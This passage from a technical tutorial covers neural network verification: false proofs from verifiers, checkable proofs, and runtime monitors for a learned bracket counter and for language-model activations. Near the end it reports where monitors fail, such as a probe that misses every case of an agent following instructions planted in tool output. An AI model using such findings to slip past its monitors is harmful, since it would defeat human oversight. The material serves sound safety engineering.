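Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may analyse different arithmetic from what the deployed network uses. The order of additions can change the result, and different processors add in different orders. During the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier rounds. They therefore published two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that accepted violations to within a millionth.

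For 2026, the organizers fixed a reference version of the software that runs the networks. A counterexample must meet the conditions on the input exactly. If the reference output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to declare another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle these borderline cases independently of the software and hardware.

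In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of operations in the environment where they run. Every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of these networks.

For most counters, the number format matters more than the order of additions. Besides causing the stall at 256, bfloat16 represents numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. Storing a reading near 80 can therefore shift it by up to 0.25, half the tolerance that separates one count from the next. If a proof assumes exact numbers and puts the highest reading at 80.4, the margin below the limit of 80.5 is 0.1, so that single rounding could break the property.

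Engineers usually allow for arithmetic differences between the verified file and the deployed model by proving a tighter bound than they need. For a bracket counter whose safe range ends at 4.5, an engineer might prove a limit of 4.4 and reserve the remaining 0.1 for these differences. Comparing the two on test strings helps estimate the size of the differences, though the tests may miss the string with the largest one.

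### Software errors and false proofs

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, and the contest only partly shows how often they matter. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept a "proved" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. This is a particular concern for the vision transformer benchmark. Its creators removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

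The count of wrong answers also includes reported violations whose counterexample was missing or invalid. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. For a range certificate, a false proof is worse than an invalid counterexample, because it removes a warning that should have been there, while an invalid counterexample only causes extra work. NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers could be of either kind. It would have placed third without them, but 86 of them wiped out its score on a benchmark where it had solved 89 per cent of the problems.

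Some tools report "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the organizers counted 55 of SobolBox's answers as wrong without the tolerance and 437 with it. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. That year, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties of two image classifiers as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples to 29 others. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The statistical method is a likely explanation, so anyone using NNV for a certificate should check which method produced the answer.

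SoundnessBench tests directly for false proofs. It includes networks and properties built to have counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. In the 2025 version every property was false, so any proof had to be wrong.

| Tool | Counterexamples found, 2025 (50 problems) | False proofs, 2025 | Solved, 2026 (60 problems) | Counted wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
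| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 27 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| PyRAT | No result | No result | 21 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | Did not enter | 53 | 0 |

The strict scoring in 2025 did not penalize the 30 false proofs. With the tolerance of a millionth, NeuralSAT's total of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 and CORA's by exactly 18, which suggests that these proofs failed by tiny margins. The 2026 version seems to include some true properties, since all five tools in the table proved 14. CORA had no wrong answers on this benchmark that year. α,β-CROWN's own team created the benchmark, which makes its perfect result in 2025 less impressive.

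An engineer can test any tool by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the activations with the bounds the tool has calculated, as the developers of ACT, another contestant, do. If even one activation falls outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain, the tool or the translation of the network is wrong. For a counter, this means running thousands of strings, including long and deeply nested ones, and checking every intermediate reading. The test takes little compute and can't show that the bounds are correct, but it would catch many of the mistakes made in cutting or unrolling a network.

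### Proofs that another program can check

A better safeguard is a verifier that writes down its reasoning, so that a much simpler program can check it. The two-input network from the comparison of bounding methods shows what such a record contains. Its output is *z* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the claim is that *z* never exceeds 2.5. The record lists four cases, according to the signs of the two sums:

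1. Both are at least 0. Then *z* = 2*x*₁, and doubling the limit *x*₁ ≤ 1 gives *z* ≤ 2.
2. Only the first is at least 0. Then *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and adding the limits *x*₁ ≤ 1 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 gives *z* ≤ 2.
3. Only the second is at least 0. Then *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and adding *x*₁ ≤ 1 and −*x*₂ ≤ 1 gives *z* ≤ 2.
4. Both are negative. Then *z* = 0.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, multiplies the listed limits by the listed numbers, and adds the results. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A mistake in the verifier's output would make the check fail, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the cases or whether its code has bugs.

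Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to a Reluplex-type verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the verifier produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra computation. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a method for generating and checking proofs. The contest does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

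The main obstacle to checking a proof is its size. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, ten rounds of splitting a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights produced 49,888 cases, and a full record would need a list of numbers for every case that closes. A checked proof also applies only to the network file in exact arithmetic, so the difference from the deployed model has to be bounded separately. For a counter with a simple mechanism, a short argument like the error bound for the leaking counter may be better, because a person can check it in a few minutes and the verifier then only has to establish the ranges of the gates and additions within a single step.

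## Turning a proved bound into a runtime monitor

A range certificate applies only to inputs in its input set, and many unfamiliar inputs lie outside that set. A runtime monitor can cover some of these inputs by checking the state variable while the model runs. It still needs an offline proof to establish which values are safe.

### Proving the later layers and checking the value

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, divided the work in this way for a network from the carmaker Audi. The network takes camera images and calculates the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can express a bend in the road as a condition on pixels, and a proof over all possible images would have to cover images that no camera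 on a road could take. They therefore cut the network near its output and proved the property only for the layers after the cut, over a set *S* of values that could arrive there:

if the values at the cut lie in *S*, the output is safe

This statement concerns only the values at the cut, so it holds for any image whose values there lie in *S*, including unfamiliar ones. A monitor in the car checks whether each image's values lie in *S* and raises an alarm if they don't.

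The team built *S* from training data by recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron. This box was often too large for a proof, so in some cases they also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differed. They could then rule out steering far to the left in a right-hand bend, but not steering straight ahead, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. A small extra network used the same values to decide whether the road was bending. If it misses a bend with probability *γ*, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − *γ*. A similar network for detecting traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the layers near the output no longer contained that information.

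For a counter, the cut lies where the network stores the count. The LSTM bracket counter has a safe range of −0.5 to 4.5. The offline proof shows that the later layers treat every reading in that range correctly, and the monitor checks after each symbol that the reading is within it. Because the limits come from the later layers, a count higher than any in the training data doesn't by itself trigger an alarm.

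The guarantee is conditional. At every step without an alarm, the later layers use the reading correctly, whatever the input, if the following assumptions hold:

- The monitor checks everything that the proof restricted. In a transformer this includes the distance from the curve of counts.
- The proof is correct and applies to the deployed weights. Fine-tuning the model afterwards invalidates it.
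- The deployed model's arithmetic matches what the verifier assumed, or the limits leave room for the difference. The networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* violate this assumption.
- The reading equals the true count. A range check cannot test this, so a counter that drifts needs a different monitor.

When the monitored variable is a count, the simplest response to an alarm is to recalculate the count with ordinary code and either correct the stored value or discard the answer. If no such code exists, the system can stop, ask a person, pass the case to a more capable model or switch to a cautious mode, which for a car might mean slowing down. Engineers should also save the input that caused the alarm, since frequent alarms suggest that the inputs have changed since training.

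### Tracking the leaking counter's error

The leaking counter multiplies its value *c* by *f* = 0.9999 at each bracket before adding or subtracting 1, and the network treats the string as complete when *c* is at most 0.5. The earlier formula for its error *e* used the true depth *n*. Since *n* = *c* − *e*, the formula becomes

*e*′ = *e* − (1 − *f*)*c*

Because the true depth cancels out, a monitor can start with *e* = 0 and subtract 0.0001 × *c* at each step, without reading the text. It raises an alarm when *e* reaches −0.5 or 0.5.

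The network treats a string as complete when *c* is below 0.5 and as incomplete when *c* is above 0.5. Since *n* is 0 when no bracket is open and at least 1 otherwise, an error smaller than 0.5 keeps *c* on the correct side of that threshold. This offline proof guarantees that every answer before the alarm is right, for strings of any length and depth, whereas the error bound proved in advance covered only 100 steps at depth 50.

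The table follows the monitor through 500 opening brackets and then 500 closing ones.

| Step | Counter | True depth | Error | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.507 | 100 | −0.493 | Nothing |
| 101 | 100.497 | 101 | −0.503 | The monitor raises an alarm |
| 500 | 487.7 | 500 | −12.3 | The string reaches its greatest depth |
| 975 | 1.2 | 25 | −23.8 | The network gives its last correct answer before the failure |
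| 976 | 0.2 | 24 | −23.8 | The network treats the string as complete |

The alarm comes 875 steps before the wrong answer, which a range check would miss.

A monitor that can recognise brackets could instead keep its own count and compare it with *c*. For plain brackets this is better, because it takes about as much computation and also detects misread symbols. The formula for *e* cannot detect them because it assumes that every bracket adds or subtracts exactly 1. Using *c* to track the error is useful when the monitor can read the activations but not the text, or when finding the true count requires a full parser, as it does for program code with brackets inside quoted strings.

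### Early alarms and false alarms

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that act on images and instructions. The paper defines the detection time as the first moment when the monitor's score exceeds a threshold, and counts a detection in a successful run as a false positive. By that definition, the alarm at step 101 is a false positive if the text ends with its brackets still open, because the network then correctly treats the text as incomplete.

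If the brackets do close, the alarm is always right. The error *e* keeps falling while *c* is positive, so it is still below −0.5 when the depth returns to 1. At that point *c* = 1 + *e* is below 0.5, so the network treats the string as complete with one bracket open, if it hasn't already made that mistake. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how many texts leave brackets open. It would be low for finished programs and could be high for code that someone is still typing.

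The warning time varies much more than the single example suggests:

| String | Alarm | Wrong answer | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest of depth 500 | Step 101 | Step 976 | 875 steps |
| Nest of depth 71 | Step 139 | Step 141 | 2 steps |
| "(" followed by repeated "()" | Step 4,056 | Step 4,057 | 1 step |

An engineer who needs more warning can lower the limit. With a limit of 0.25, the alarm for the nest of depth 71 comes at step 72, which gives 69 steps of warning. But the monitor also raises alarms for single nests of depth 51 to 70, which the network handles correctly.

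The best limit depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through an example in which a missed error costs $50 and an unnecessary human review costs $0.42. At those costs, it pays to review any answer with more than about a 0.84 per cent chance of being wrong. Both costs are assumptions, and the paper does not claim that its cost figures would carry over to a real system.

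A monitor can also predict what will happen next. *ProbGuard* (2025) fits a Markov chain, a model of how likely each state is to follow another, to the behaviour of a language-model agent. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. A similar model of how often brackets close could postpone alarms for texts that will probably end with brackets open, but the monitor would then depend on brackets closing about as often in unfamiliar texts as in familiar ones.

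### When the forget gate is known only within a range

The forget gate of a trained LSTM varies from step to step. A monitor that can read the gate simply uses its current value in the formula. If the monitor sees only *c*, it has to keep a lowest and a highest possible error. While *c* is positive, these change as follows:

lowest *e*′ = lowest *e* − (1 − lowest *f*) × *c*

highest *e*′ = highest *e* − (1 − highest *f*) × *c*

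The monitor can now raise an alarm for a possible error, when one end of the range has reached the limit, or for a certain error, when the whole range lies beyond it. The table gives the step at which the monitor raises each alarm for the nest of depth 500 when the real value of *f* is still 0.9999.

| What the monitor knows about *f* | Possible error | Certain error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.9999 | 101 | 101 |
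| Between 0.99985 and 0.99995 | 83 | 143 |
| Between 0.9998 and 1 | 72 | Never |

In the last case the gate might be exactly 1, so the monitor can't rule out a perfect counter. The monitor still gives its first warning in time, but with more false alarms.

Uncertainty about the additions is a bigger problem. If each addition can be off by 0.001 in either direction, the range of possible errors widens by 0.002 per step and reaches a limit by step 500 at the latest, even if the counter has made no mistake. Such a monitor needs regular resets, for example at the start of each document. Rounding also causes problems. A bfloat16 counter that stalls at 256 no longer follows the formula, so the monitor would compute an error near zero while the real error grows.

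### Monitors built from training activations

Most published monitors are not based on a proved safe range. Their designers record activations on the training data, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input produces different activations. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) notes that designs from machine learning and from formal methods look similar but draw the boundary between normal and abnormal differently.

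In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each ReLU in a layer near the output is on (positive) or off. After training, they run the network on the training images again and store, for each class, the patterns of all the images it classifies correctly. In operation, the monitor checks whether each new image's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class and raises an alarm if it isn't.

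Exact matching is too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in up to *γ* positions. With three neurons and *γ* = 1, the stored pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of bit strings. Lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons.

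| Images | *γ* | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network misclassified only 3.27 per cent of the traffic signs, but the monitor with exact matching (*γ* = 0) flagged 32.92 per cent, and about nine in ten of those alarms were false. The two percentages probably refer to different sets of images, because this monitor covered only the stop sign. If its set had 240 images, which fits the monitor's results exactly, raising *γ* from 0 to 3 reduced false alarms from 71 to 5 and correct alarms only from 8 to 6. That is a good tradeoff, but the evidence is only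 a handful of images. For the digits, the network misclassified 1.19 per cent, and the share of those errors that the monitor caught fell from about 69 per cent at *γ* = 0 to 16 per cent at *γ* = 2.

On-off patterns would be a poor choice for monitoring a count held in one number, because 5 and 500 both count as on. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the actual values instead. It divides each class's training activations into clusters and stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster as a box. The monitor accepts a prediction if the activations lie inside any box for the predicted class. In the paper's small example, the training inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for another. An input assigned to this class with values of 0.02 and 0.45 would set off an alarm.

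Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some classes in a dataset and then showing them all the classes. On clothing images, the networks tended to be as confident about the unknown classes as about the known ones, so their errors on the unknown classes were silent failures. Checking 10,000 digits took about 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on-off patterns in one layer. When they added test images of the known classes to the boxes, the false alarms disappeared and detection often barely changed. This suggests many false alarms came from too little training data.

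A box also accepts regions where no training data lie. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, point out that a box for *d* neurons has 2ᵈ corners, or about 10¹² for 40 neurons, so most must contain no training data. They found that networks often make overconfident predictions in such corners, and retrained the later layers to be less confident there. This weakness also matters when a network stores a count along a curve. The smallest box around a circle includes its centre, the point in the box farthest from any valid count, so a box monitor would accept an activation there.

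*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also builds boxes from inputs that the network got wrong. The monitor accepts an activation that lies only in boxes from correct behaviour, marks it as uncertain if it lies in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects it. If many activations remain uncertain even with small boxes, the layer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the engineer should monitor a different layer.

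### Fewer false alarms from small disturbances

Slight changes in lighting can push activations just outside a box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses bound propagation to help build the monitor. For each training input, the method calculates bounds on every monitored neuron over all inputs that differ from it by at most *Δ* in any value, then enlarges the box to include those bounds. The monitor therefore can't raise an alarm for any input that close to a training input. An on-off monitor marks a neuron "don't care" if changes of up to *Δ* could switch it on or off. The pattern 1, –, –, 0 stands for four patterns, and the decision diagram can store it without listing them.

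On a laboratory race track, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.125 per cent means a false alarm about every 80 seconds. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm.

### Proving that a learned condition is safe

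None of the monitors based only on training data can guarantee that an accepted answer is right. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) learns rules from data and then tries to prove them. It fits a decision tree to the activations of one layer, which gives rules such as "if these neurons are above these values, the answer is 5", and uses Marabou to try to prove each rule. For the digit 5, the proof took 15 seconds, and on test images the rule covered 78 per cent of the relevant cases without an error. But this rule concerns the ten neurons at the end of the network. For a rule about the digit 2, one layer earlier, Marabou excluded six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

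The proofs also assume that the input and the layer's values stay within the ranges seen for the training images that satisfy the rule, so a monitor that relies on such a proof has to check those ranges as well as the rule. Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool, without proofs, on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used fewer than 500 images and a layer with 263,168 activations. Of the test images that matched the rule for errors, only 36 per cent were errors, and these made up just 8 per cent of all errors. With so many activations and so few images, it is easy for a tree to fit rules that hold only by chance.

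### Monitors on language-model activations

Monitors for language models are usually probes trained to recognise errors or harmful requests. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to detect wrong tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. Some of these errors are silent because the model supplies a wrong value of the right type. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a random wrong call gets a higher score than a random correct one, was above 0.80 for most models and layers. On average, it was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The number of false alarms depends on the score at which a probe flags a call. If a model makes 1,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong, a probe that catches 90 of the errors but also flags a third of the correct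 calls would raise 300 false alarms, more than three for each error it caught.

Long inputs are particularly hard for monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks in long prompts, because a short request hardly changes the average. A probe that adds up the highest scores from 20 scoring functions missed none but flagged 82.14 per cent of harmless long prompts, because more tokens give more chances of a high score. Both were trained only on short prompts. A third probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, missed 3.03 per cent of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.23 per cent.

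Kramár and colleagues also passed cases with middling scores to a larger model. When they passed on about 8 per cent of cases, the probe and the larger model together had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. An engineer could apply a similar approach to possible and certain counting errors, recounting only when the range of possible errors includes a limit.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the false-alarm rates that users would accept, as Gao found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). One monitor, meant to detect when an agent follows instructions planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for at most 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such instructions. On two easier tasks, monitors with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 detected 64 and 72 per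 cent of cases, respectively.

Thresholds also failed to carry over to new data. In the test with planted instructions, the two main activation-based monitors had thresholds set for a 10 per cent false alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1 per cent. Under the same assumption, a counter checked at each of 1,000 symbols, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm per symbol, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

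### What a monitor can guarantee

A proof about the later layers guarantees that they use the value correctly whenever the monitor raises no alarm. Pattern and box monitors instead guarantee that an alarm means the activations lie outside a stored set, which includes those of all correctly classified training inputs. These monitors can still raise an alarm on a right answer or accept a wrong one. The version that allows for small disturbances also guarantees that there are no alarms close to the training data.

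Other guarantees are statistical. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a learned summary of recent images to calculate a lower bound on how well a system meets a requirement, which is similar to reading a count from activations. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *α* at any given time, but this doesn't limit the chance of an error somewhere in a long run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) addresses this with a sequential test of whether a system still behaves as a probabilistic model predicts. The test's guarantee covers the whole run, even if the run has no fixed end.

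Engineers can also calibrate an alarm threshold on harmless examples. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent examples to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 5 per cent of future cases will trigger a false alarm. With fewer, there is too great a chance that all the examples fall below a threshold that is too low. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the monitor could not set a threshold and raised no alarms. The guarantee also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples, and unfamiliar inputs break this assumption.

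### Which failures each monitor detects

The table applies these designs to the five ways a learned counter can fail. The last three rows are inferences from how the monitors work, since none of the studies tested the monitors on counters.

| Monitor | Detects | Usually misses | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check with proved limits | Saturation; a precision stall above the limit | Drift, misleading inputs, output failures | One readout and two comparisons |
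| Error tracked from the counter | Drift | Saturation, precision stalls, misleading inputs, output failures | One multiplication, one subtraction and two comparisons |
| Comparison with the reference count | Drift, precision stalls, misleading inputs | Output failures; saturation in layers after the reading | Updating the true count, one readout and one subtraction |
| On-off patterns | Misleading inputs that switch other neurons | Saturation, drift, precision stalls | One lookup (about 1.7 ms per image for 40 neurons) |
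| Boxes from training data | Counts above those in training | Drift within the usual range; activations in empty parts of the box | Up to two comparisons per neuron and box (about 0.2 ms per image for four layers) |
| Probe trained on errors | Errors similar to those in its training data | Unfamiliar errors, especially on long inputs | One multiplication per entry of the activation vector |

Reading the activations adds little delay. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Gao found no measurable delay when processing one input at a time and a delay of 0.067 per cent when processing eight at once. For a bracket counter, an engineer could therefore run the range check and the comparison with the reference count together. The engineer would still need a separate check on the answer itself to catch output failures.
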